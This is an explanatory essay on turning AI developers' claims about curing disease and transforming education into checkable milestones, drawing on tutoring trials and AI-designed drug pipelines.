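# Turning AI developers' benefit claims into checkable public milestones

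## What do AI developers promise, and why can so little of it be checked?

A benefit claim is a public statement by an AI developer that its technology will benefit society, such as by curing cancer or solving climate change. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have made many such claims, usually through their chief executives. Few include a firm date or a number, and almost none specify who would decide whether they came true.

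On 15 August 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage, in which Amodei also called the line about AI curing cancer a cliché, said that "most people think it is deceptive", and argued that only "actually curing cancer" would win people round. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported that he also spoke of "early glimmers" of results in biology and vowed to make no empty promises until there were accomplishments to show.

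The predictions continued. By 28 August, *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (The News International, 2026) had reported a post in which Amodei said AI could help cure most human diseases within five to ten years. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported the same range in late September. On 10 November, Anthropic released a video for investors ahead of its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in the video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

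### The main claims

The fullest version of the disease claim came two years earlier, when Amodei (2024) predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He observed that a few discoveries, roughly one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. The same small group of researchers tends to make these discoveries, and he argued that many could have come much earlier. One example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Amodei inferred that biology lacks talent more than anything else, and guessed that AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

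Those years start when what Amodei calls "powerful AI" arrives, not when the essay was published. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and that can work alone for days or weeks, direct laboratory equipment through a computer, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. If it arrived in 2026, the results would follow between about 2031 and 2036.

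The essay also makes a different prediction for each disease. For cancer, falls of 95 percent or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible", though some rare and difficult cancers may persist. Alzheimer's becomes preventable, but damage already done may be very hard to reverse. The essay lists heart disease under improved treatment, and most mental illness "can probably be cured". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) contrasted this with the investor video, where one phrase covers all four diseases and the sentence giving the deadline doesn't make it conditional on powerful AI.

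Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a similar claim on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with AI's help. Asked whether that meant an end to disease, he said it was within reach, "Maybe within the next decade or so" (Fanatical Futurist, *Biotech and enhanced humans*, 2025). He was more specific about drug design. In the same interview, he said that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that he hoped to cut that to "maybe months or maybe even weeks" (CBS News, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*). People retelling such claims tend to drop the hedges. Nickson (2026), who interviewed Hassabis for *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, billed the interview, without a "maybe", as an account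 of how DeepMind "aims to cure every disease within the next decade".

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Abundant Intelligence*, a post of 23 September 2025, that "if AI stays on the trajectory that we think it will", then "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute" it could work out how to cure cancer, or provide a customised tutor for every student on Earth. (Gigawatts measure the electricity that the data centres draw.) Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman* (2025) quotes the post at length. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, predicted in November 2026 that AI would make significant strides in biology and health, including the treatment of disease, over the next 12 to 18 months.

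Climate claims are even looser. Altman's September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* predicts that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" will eventually become commonplace. Many others have made claims about what AI will do for the climate, and auditors have examined 154 such statements.

| Claim | Time allowed | What would count as success | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2024: "fixing the climate" | "Eventually" | Not stated | None in the passage |
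| Amodei, October 2024: 50 to 100 years of biological progress | 5 to 10 years, from an unknown start | Different for each disease; for cancer, a possible 95 percent fall | "Powerful AI" arrives |
| Hassabis, April 2025: an end to disease | "Maybe" a decade or so | Not stated | None in the quoted words |
| Altman, September 2025: a way to cure cancer | None | AI "can figure out how" | 10 gigawatts, and AI stays on its expected path |
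| Brockman, November 2026: significant strides in health | 12 to 18 months | Not stated | None reported |
| Amodei, November 2026: four diseases become "relics" | Less than a decade | Not stated | None in the sentence |

### What the claims leave open

Nobody in the table names a judge, which causes trouble even before anyone asks whether a disease has been cured. Amodei's 2024 prediction cannot fail until somebody declares that powerful AI has arrived. The definition of powerful AI has half a dozen parts, and several are matters of opinion, such as whether a model is smarter than a Nobel laureate in "most relevant fields". A company whose cures were late could therefore sincerely claim that the prediction period had only just begun. The November 2026 version is better in this respect because, taken literally, it sets a deadline of November 2036.

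The threshold is even less clear, because "relics of the past" could mean several things. The essay expresses the hope that disease will one day sound to children the way scurvy, smallpox and bubonic plague sound to adults now, but smallpox no longer exists outside laboratories, while plague still infects people every year. The ambiguity matters especially for cancer, which covers more than 200 diseases that together kill more than 188,000 people a week, according to the AI policy publication Transformer. If deaths fell by 95 percent, cancer would still kill close to half a million people a year. That would be one of medicine's greatest achievements, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it had made cancer a relic.

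"Years of progress" has no agreed unit either. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for some decades, so one way to measure progress is to count how many years of that trend AI delivers. At 2 percent a year, the death rate falls by 64 percent in fifty years and 87 percent in a hundred, and takes nearly 150 years to fall by 95 percent. By this measure, AI could deliver the full century of progress against cancer deaths and still fall short of the 95 percent reduction that the same essay calls possible. A defender and a critic could therefore both quote the essay accurately and reach opposite conclusions.

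Altman's claim gives a number for computing power but none for the benefit. Transformer put the computing power of the world's AI data centres at an estimated 30 gigawatts in August 2026, three times his figure, and cancer remains uncured. This does not refute him, because he said "maybe" and did not specify whose 10 gigawatts he meant, how long they would have to run, or whether they would be used for anything besides cancer.

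Such gaps make the dispute that followed the investor video hard to settle. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the ten-year timeline impossible. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, thought it unlikely because large parts of biology remain unknown and progress still depends on the pace of randomised trials in people, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *礼来CEO回应"AI十年内攻克癌症"* (2026). Ricks expects steady, gradual progress and Amodei expects something far faster, but the two men could not write down a bet based on what has been said so far, because they would first have to agree on what Amodei had predicted.

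### Forecasts, goals and commitments

Amodei uses the word "promises" in his August post, as do most of his critics. The word covers three kinds of statement, some of which bind the speaker much more than others.

A forecast is a statement of how likely something is. A meteorologist who gives a 70 percent chance of rain on Saturday has no duty to make it rain. A goal is a result someone aims for without guaranteeing it, such as finishing a marathon in under four hours. A commitment is a result or an action someone promises to deliver, as when a plumber says the boiler will work by Friday.

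By this test, nearly everything in the table is a forecast, and a weak one because it doesn't state how likely the event is. Amodei describes the contents of his essay as guesses and writes that his list of medical advances "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details". Altman's *Abundant Intelligence* sets a goal of building a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, which The Independent noted would probably take years to reach. None of the statements is a commitment. No company has committed to curing anything by any date, so failing to do so would not break a commitment.

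Anthropic's promises are less specific where they carry more legal weight. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its charter. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the American securities regulator before selling shares, defines that benefit as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This definition includes no disease, measure or date. The founders' letter to investors, which Constantin quotes, names diseases but says that AI will speed up medicine, "potentially curing" them. The deadline of less than a decade comes from the chief executive, who gave it in a video and introduced it with "I think".

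Benefit claims also differ in whether they count inputs, outputs or outcomes. In a school reading scheme, the money spent on books is an input, the lessons taught are an output, and the number of children who can read at the end is an outcome. Altman's 10 gigawatts are an input, as is the $70 billion or more that, according to Transformer, went into bringing AI into the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. The 200 million protein structures that DeepMind's model predicted in a single year are an output. So is the time needed to write up a clinical trial, which Anthropic's founders say their work can cut "from months to minutes"; anyone with access to the reports could test that by checking how long they took to write. A fall in cancer deaths would be an outcome.

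Developers can already document many inputs and outputs, but their best-known claims are about outcomes, for which there is little evidence. Transformer found that no drug labelled as discovered by AI had reached the market as of August 2026. Even an approved drug would be only an output until it helped patients live longer.

### What the claims are used for

None of this would matter much if the claims were idle talk. They do work for the companies long before anyone can check them.

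Such promises help developers raise money. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* links Altman's post to a planned $100 billion investment by the chipmaker Nvidia, and the "relics of the past" line was part of a pitch to people deciding whether to buy shares. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, called that line an overpromise and compared it to the claims of Elizabeth Holmes, whom an American jury convicted of defrauding investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos. The comparison is imperfect because Holmes made claims about an existing machine, which outsiders could eventually test. Nobody can test a forecast about the mid-2030s in 2026, when investors must decide what the shares are worth.

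The claims also serve to win public trust. Four days before Amodei's post, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was telling prospective investors its work in healthcare and biology would improve public feeling about AI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism*. Real results might well do that, but predictions without results may worsen public feeling, even toward firms that promised less. Jory Bell, who invests in AI-driven biology at the firm Playground Global, told Transformer that companies that take millions or billions of dollars by promising to cure all disease are "potentially poisoning the well".

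Some AI executives also want drug regulation to change. In an essay on AI policy quoted by Transformer, Amodei argued that if his predictions are correct, many treatments will soon "work really well out of the blue", and that drug regulators should not be excessively sceptical of them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, asked the American government in August 2026 to streamline how it tests and approves new treatments. Many scientists with no stake in AI also want faster trials, so the proposals may have merit regardless of what AI achieves. But Amodei openly bases his argument on a forecast, so a government asked to change its rules on that basis has good reason to check whether the forecast is proving accurate.

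### The case for vagueness

Developers have a serious reason for avoiding dates, because nobody can schedule research. Amodei argues in his essay that cells and animals grow at their own speed, that many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and that a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten. Important discoveries also often come from small projects that nobody thought promising at the time, which makes them hard to schedule. A company that promised a cure for a particular cancer by June 2031 would be claiming knowledge that no scientist has.

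This is a good argument against promising outcomes on fixed dates, but a much weaker one for leaving everything else open. A developer can say what success against a disease would look like without knowing when it will come, as Amodei did, with hedges, in his 95 percent figure. It can also express uncertainty about timing as a range of years or a probability. The argument does not apply to things a company controls directly, such as how much computing power it gives to medical research or how many trials it pays for. It is also hard to reconcile with the investor video, in which the date was the one thing Amodei did supply.

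## What turns a promise into a milestone that can be checked?

In a 2023 TED talk, Sal Khan said that AI would probably bring "the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" by "giving every student on the planet an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor". Khan runs Khan Academy, a large American non-profit that offers online lessons and exercises, and it had just built a chatbot called Khanmigo on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Three years later, WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet* reported his concession that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for many students. Some people concluded that AI tutoring had failed. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan replied that he had meant only the first version and that a better one was coming.

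The 2023 prediction cannot settle this argument, because Khan didn't define a transformation or give a date for it. Decision analysts, who study how people should choose under uncertainty, check such wording with the clarity test, also known as the clairvoyant test. Ronald Howard described it in *Decision Analysis* (1988). The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every future fact, including every newspaper report and instrument reading, but has no judgment. A statement passes if the clairvoyant could say whether it came true without asking what any of the words mean.

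A clairvoyant could tell you whether "At least one millimetre of rain will fall at Heathrow's weather station on Saturday" is true, but would have to ask what "miserable" means before judging "Saturday will be miserable." Khan's prediction has the same problem. Even a clairvoyant who knew every exam result for the next century would have to ask how big a change counts as a transformation and what makes a tutor amazing.

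### The parts of a milestone

A milestone that passes the test needs a measure, the thing to count. Without one, people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the milestone was met. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of asking whether Waymo, the driverless taxi company, will expand to London. "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these could come months apart. According to OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries*, the countries in its education programme share an ambition "to improve learning outcomes", which could mean higher exam marks or fewer students dropping out. A precise measure can also be the wrong one. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) advises policymakers to ask what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. The number of students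 with a Khanmigo account is easy to count, but it doesn't show whether they learned anything.

The baseline is the starting level or expected trend. Children get better at maths every year with or without AI, so a developer that sets no baseline can take credit for gains that come from ordinary schooling.

A threshold sets how much change is enough, and a date sets the deadline. Without them, the speaker can say that the promised event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) found both excuses among forecasters in trouble. Even small gaps in wording can cause disputes. A checklist in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes whether a cut-off means "at least 50 percent" or "more than 50 percent". Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reported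 that OpenAI planned to "eventually" release its tools for measuring how students learn with AI, which leaves no date after which the release would be late.

If nobody names a data source in advance, each side can choose the numbers that suit it. Khan's reply cites gains on state tests in Newark, New Jersey, while a critic could cite a less favourable trial in Tennessee. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that trial, a two-year study of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools. Oreopoulos and Low used MAP, a maths test that the school district already gave to all students each trimester, so the scores came from the same source whether or not a student had the AI tutor.

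The adjudicator applies the rules. Without one, the company usually ends up judging whether it kept its own promise. An adjudicator is especially useful when no published statistic answers the question. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, includes the question of how much human labour automation will replace. Answering it means estimating how many fewer hours people would need to produce what they produced in 2023, or a close substitute, which could take a small research project. For questions with no clear source, the list proposes that a "resolution council" decide the answer. Even a vague claim can then pass the clairvoyant test, because the clairvoyant can foresee how the council will rule, but the argument shifts to who sits on the council.

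A milestone also needs a rule, written beforehand, for deciding unclear cases. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone of a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini model, with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes. The feature raised scores by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. But the published p-value of 0.029 implies that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.49. If Google had promised a gain of 0.2 without such a rule, its supporters could say that the estimate met the target, and its critics could say that the true gain might be close to zero.

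A rule for revisions states who may change the terms, and until when. Without one, a company can lower its target as the date approaches. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for trials, shows changes to an entry in "before" and "after" columns. Oreopoulos and Low registered their trial there. They planned to leave out one understaffed school in the second year only, but later dropped it from both years. Because the plan is public, readers can see and judge the change. AI products also need a rule about versions, since developers update them often. For example, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default in January 2026, while the Tennessee trial was still running.

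The last part of a checkable milestone is a consequence. Without one, the date can pass and nobody has to mention it. A modest consequence would be to require the developer to publish the result by a set day and explain any missed target.

### Which milestones are worth setting?

A milestone can have all these parts and still be worthless as evidence. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give the example of asking whether the Red Sox will win baseball's World Series. The answer will be perfectly clear, but it will tell nobody anything about the dangers of AI. A diagnostic milestone is one that a developer is far more likely to meet if its claim is true than if it is false. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

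P(met | claim true) / P(met | claim false)

where P(met | claim true) is the probability of meeting the milestone if the claim is true. A ratio of 1 means that success is no evidence at all. To update a belief, multiply the odds that the claim is true by this ratio.

Suppose a developer claims that its AI tutor teaches about as well as a human, and a school official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that this is true. The developer promises a gain of 0.05 standard deviations over usual teaching. That is a low bar, because ordinary maths practice software generally produces gains of 0.05 to 0.20, according to the research that Oreopoulos and Low review. Say the developer has a 95 percent chance of meeting the target if its claim is true and an 80 percent chance if it is false. Success is then only about 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true, so it should raise the official's estimate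 only to 34 percent. With a target of 0.25, the chances might be 60 percent and 5 percent. Success would then be 12 times as likely if the claim is true, and should raise the estimate to 84 percent.

In Tennessee, Khanmigo and the exercises that came with it raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, which would have met the easier target. Oreopoulos and Low found that this was similar to what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI. Targets that existing trends would meet anyway have the same weakness. If a district's scores have been rising by two points a year, a promise that AI will raise them by two points next year could be met even if AI had no effect.

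An easy target is more informative than a hard one only when the developer misses it. If the developer missed the target of 0.05, the official's estimate should fall to about 10 percent, since even mediocre software would probably have met it. Missing the harder target would lower the estimate only to 15 percent.

Targets can also be too hard. Karger and colleagues point out that a good question needs a realistic chance of coming out yes, as well as a ratio far from 1. A promise that AI will put every child two years ahead by next summer would be strong evidence if it came true, but nobody expects that even if AI tutors are excellent, so we would learn almost nothing from a miss.

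One way to find useful milestones is to ask people who disagree what would change their minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Conditional Trees* for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and its risks, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would shift their views. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting platforms. With so few forecasters, that figure is very rough, and the process took a lot of work. But a developer and its critics could do the same for a benefit claim with far less work, since they would need only a handful of milestones.

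### From inputs to outcomes

Developers face a trade-off between milestones they can control and milestones that give strong evidence of a benefit. A company can promise to put its AI tutor into 500 schools by September and be fairly sure of doing it, but schools could install the tutor even if it didn't help students. Better exam results would be much stronger evidence, but they depend on teachers and students the company doesn't control. In medicine, outcomes depend on regulators, hospitals and rival companies. Karger and colleagues describe a similar problem in forecasting, where the most important questions may take decades to settle and it's doubtful how relevant the quicker ones are. They recommend asking some of both.

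A developer can also set a series of milestones from inputs to outcomes, each leading to the next and each with its own date. If the final outcome doesn't arrive, people can then see which step failed. Nobody set such a series for Khanmigo in advance, but the Tennessee trial supplies the data to reconstruct one.

| Link | Possible milestone | Result in Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The tutor is available in daily maths sessions | Achieved |
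| First use | Nearly all students try it | 96 percent sent it at least one message |
| Regular use | Students ask it for help after mistakes | The median student messaged it in 17 percent of exercise sessions that included a mistake |
| Outcome | Maths scores rise by more than software alone achieves | The gain was similar to that from the same software without AI |

Students did not use Khanmigo regularly, so the chain failed at that step. Most of the messages they did send were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. With test scores alone, a developer might have concluded that the tutor explained maths badly and spent a year improving its explanations. The usage data suggest the problem was instead how little students engaged with it, and Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to join in without waiting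 for students to ask.

Improving one link doesn't guarantee that the next will improve. In a small companion experiment in one class, the same researchers varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after mistakes. Help from the AI made students more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain. Sam Altman has suggested that AI could give every student on Earth a customised tutor, but that concerns only the first link.

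A developer can also make different kinds of statement about different links, such as committing to inputs, setting a goal for use, and forecasting the outcome. If it has an 80 percent chance of completing each of four links once the previous one is in place, it has a 41 percent chance of completing all four. Publishing the separate probabilities would show which link the developer considers weakest.

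OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Its Learning Lab, a research programme on AI in education, plans to combine long studies with shorter ones that give earlier signals, according to Stanford SCALE's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*. OpenAI says some of the lab's questions may take years to answer. That timescale is reasonable for the outcomes, but OpenAI could still set dates for the early signals.

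### What did the AI contribute?

Even if a benefit arrives on time, AI may not have caused it. Researchers can't directly observe what would have happened without the AI (the counterfactual), so they estimate it from a comparison group. Random assignment is the most reliable way to form one, because it stops keener students or better schools from ending up mostly in one group. Oreopoulos and Low, for example, randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khanmigo.

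What the comparison group receives matters just as much. In 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools, the comparison sessions included other practice software, and the students with Khanmigo also got exercises matched to their test scores. The trial therefore measured the effect of the whole package, not of the tutor alone. In Sierra Leone, the comparison classes did their regular classwork, so the result shows that lessons with Gemini beat ordinary lessons, but other software might have beaten them too. In a trial described in its *Launched*, the education company Eedi included a group taught by humans without AI, partly to find out what AI adds to human tutoring. The cleanest way to isolate the AI's effect is to give the comparison group the same product with the AI switched off.

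Researchers also have to count the students who ignored the tutor. Khan writes that "for students who engaged", Khanmigo worked as intended, but those students may be more motivated and would often have done better anyway. Specialists in educational software call a version of this the "5 percent problem", because the best results often come from a small minority of heavy users.

When a benefit reaches everyone at once, there is no comparison group, but a developer can pre-register a baseline. Before the work starts, it publishes the trend it expects without AI and the method it used to estimate that trend. Comparing results with this baseline gives weaker evidence than a randomised trial because something else, such as the curriculum, may change in the meantime. But it prevents the developer from choosing the most flattering trend line after seeing the results.

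Developers should also disclose what the AI did and what people did. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier trial in five British schools in which AI drafted messages to students and an expert tutor vetted each one before sending it. The students did at least as well as those with human tutors alone. This is good evidence that AI can assist a tutor, but a company that reported it simply as a success for "AI tutoring" would omit the tutor's review of every message.

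### Rewriting a promise

A developer could start with a short version of Khan's prediction: "AI will transform education by giving every student an amazing personal tutor." The first improvement is to name a measure.

> Our AI tutor will improve students' maths scores.

A promise that AI will improve learning can be checked only if it states how much improvement counts, and compared with what. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, and practice software raises them by 0.05 to 0.20. For practice software to match human tutoring, AI would therefore have to add roughly 0.10 to 0.25 standard deviations. A threshold of 0.15 falls within that range.

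> Students with our AI tutor will score at least 0.15 standard deviations higher in maths than students without it.

This version has a threshold and part of a baseline. But the clairvoyant doesn't know which students or which test the developer means, when those students will take it, or what the other students will be using.

> In spring 2029, American students in grades 6 to 8 who receive our AI tutor by lottery will score at least 0.15 standard deviations higher on the MAP maths test than students who receive the same software with the tutor switched off.

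The promise has narrowed from every student in the world to one subject in three American school grades. A developer that wants credit for more can add milestones for other subjects and countries. Most of the remaining questions are about procedure, and the full terms could settle them as follows.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Measure | Average MAP maths score of everyone in the lottery who takes the test, including students who never use the tutor |
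| Baseline | Average score of the students with the tutor switched off, adjusted for scores at the start of the year |
| Threshold | A difference of at least 0.15 standard deviations, before rounding |
| Date | Tests between 1 April and 31 May 2029, after a full school year of access |
| Data source | School districts' own test records, from at least 100 public schools |
| Adjudicator | A university team, named before the lottery, that the developer cannot dismiss |
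| Unclear cases | A 95 percent confidence interval that includes zero counts as a miss; if fewer than 100 schools supply records, the trial runs again the following year |
| Revisions | No changes to the terms after 1 August 2028; the developer may update the tutor but must log each update publicly |
| Consequence | The adjudicator publishes the result by 30 September 2029; after a miss, the developer stops advertising the tutor as raising maths scores |

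The milestone requires 100 schools because small trials give imprecise estimates. With a margin of error as wide as the one in Sierra Leone, a tutor that did add 0.15 would usually fail the confidence-interval rule, and the developer would miss its milestone even though its claim was true.

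## How could "AI will cure disease" be given dates and numbers?

A new drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years to develop (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*), whereas researchers can test a maths tutor in one school year. A developer that promises cures therefore needs interim milestones, or nobody will learn much about its progress until about 2040.

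The promise also needs to name a disease. A promise to cure "cancer" could mean a treatment for one rare leukaemia or a cure for all 200 or more types of cancer. The choice of disease affects how hard the promise is to keep. Transformer points out that cystic fibrosis and sickle cell anaemia each come from a single molecular fault, whereas cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's do not. A developer that could choose the disease afterwards would choose whichever turned out to be easiest. "Pancreatic cancer that has spread to other organs" is specific enough for a milestone.

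### From target to approved drug

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Scientists choose the target, design a molecule that acts on it, and test that molecule in cells and animals. If it looks safe enough, they test it in people in three phases. A regulator such as the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether doctors may prescribe it.

The figures below for the three phases are from the FDA, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The discovery time is from Insilico Medicine (2026), which designs drugs with AI.

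| Stage | What happens | Typical time | Share that move on | Can AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Scientists pick a target and design a molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | Varies widely | Yes, a lot |
| Cell and animal tests | They look for harm before anyone takes the drug | Often a year or more | Varies widely | Partly; animals still have to react to the drug |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people take it, to find a safe dose | Several months | About 70 percent | A little |
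| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients take it, to see if it seems to work | Several months to 2 years | About 33 percent | Recruitment, but not the wait for patients to respond |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients take it, to see if it beats the alternative | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30 percent | Recruitment, but not the wait for patients to respond |
| Review | The regulator examines the evidence | Roughly 6 months to a year | Most | Partly, by speeding up the paperwork |

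Multiplying the three pass rates shows that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through Phase 3.

So far AI has saved the most time in discovery. Insilico says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project and takes 12 to 18 months on average to choose one for further testing. This usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, so AI saves about two of the 15 years, which would still leave 13.

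Raising the success rate would matter more. If AI doubled the share of drugs that pass Phase 2, and nothing else changed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs. Phase 2 is where scientists usually find out whether they were right about the disease. A molecule can be safe, easy to absorb and well shaped for its target, and still fail to help patients because the target was wrong.

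### Where AI-designed drugs stand

AIAIAI.FYI found no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval when it last checked its list on 18 November 2026. Three candidates are close enough to approval to matter for any milestone set now.

| Drug and company | Disease | Stage | Next result | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Plaque psoriasis | FDA review | Decision expected early 2027 | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds |
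| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Phase 3 | Late 2028 to early 2029 | Improved an antibody's binding and how long it lasts |
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Phase 3 | October 2029 | Proposed the target and designed the molecule |

Zasocitinib has by far the best evidence. In two Phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent of those on placebo. More than 90 percent of the patients who responded kept the benefit through week 60, according to AJMC (2026).

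Rentosertib is the better test of what AI can do alone, but there is much less evidence that it works. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico gave the drug or a placebo to 71 patients for 12 weeks and measured their forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while those on placebo lost 20.3. That is encouraging, because the approved drugs only slow the decline. But Insilico split the patients among four groups, so each average comes from about 18 people. The trial mainly aimed to check safety, according to its registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)*.

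Companies often follow a small trial like this with a larger one, called Phase 2b, before starting Phase 3. Insilico decided to skip that step in China (Citeline, *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*), which saves time but makes a Phase 3 failure more likely. The first Phase 3 patient took a dose in September 2026, and Insilico plans to enrol about 320 people at 47 Chinese centres and treat each for a year. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the drug would be "the first and only of its kind" if it outperformed the standard of care and changed the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). However, the trial compares the drug with placebo, so a good result would not necessarily show that it beats the approved drugs.

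Among drugs at earlier stages, Insilico reports 31 molecules chosen for development, of which 13 have clearance for human trials and 8 are in Phase 1. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug did not get beyond an early-stage trial.

### What counts as "AI-discovered"?

If the FDA approves zasocitinib in early 2027, people will disagree about whether it is the first AI-discovered drug. World Pharma Today has reported that AI helped Nimbus Therapeutics find the compound. But Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research, Peter Tummino, said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a compound it identified in 2020. AI also did not find the drug's target. Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, which acts on the same protein, won approval for psoriasis in 2022, according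 to BioPharma Dive.

If a stricter definition requires AI to have found both the target and the molecule, the first success would probably be rentosertib. One of its lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3, if all goes well, which means about 2030. The stricter definition therefore makes the expected date of the first success roughly three years later. A milestone should also specify whether approval in China counts, since rentosertib's trial is there.

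Under a looser definition that counted any use of machine learning, a developer could meet a target for "AI-discovered drugs" even if AI had made no difference, because large biomedical projects now use machine learning almost everywhere. Transformer describes people on X presenting Moderna's cancer vaccine as proof that AI now discovers cancer vaccines, because Moderna used machine learning to develop it.

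A milestone can avoid most of this argument by requiring separate answers on whether AI proposed the target, whether it designed the molecule, and whose AI did the work. The last question matters because none of the three drugs in the table comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If rentosertib succeeds, it will support the claim that AI can help cure disease, but it will not show that any of those companies kept its word. The developer should publish its answers before the first person takes the drug, when nobody knows whether the drug will be worth claiming credit for.

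### What would 40 drugs show?

A single approval proves little, since drugs discovered without AI win approval too. A better test is whether AI-discovered drugs succeed more often. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues made the first systematic count and found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1 and 4 of 10 had passed Phase 2. Dubach's summary of the results gives the projected success rate across all phases as 9 to 18 percent.

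With samples this small, the true Phase 1 rate could plausibly be from 68 to 97 percent, and the Phase 2 rate from 12 to 74 percent. The results are consistent with a large improvement, no improvement, or a decline. Bilodeau also reports that AI drugs tend to do better in Phase 1 but that the advantage might not last.

Optimists argue that newer drugs could do better because the tools for designing them are improving. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company founded by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, has a new system that correctly predicted where a small molecule would sit on a protein about half the time in the hardest test cases. That is double the rate of the earlier AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Dubach considers it "plausible but unproven" that a better grasp of protein structure will lead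 to more Phase 2 successes. Better structural knowledge would help most with drugs that fail because the molecule is poor, and least with those aimed at the wrong target.

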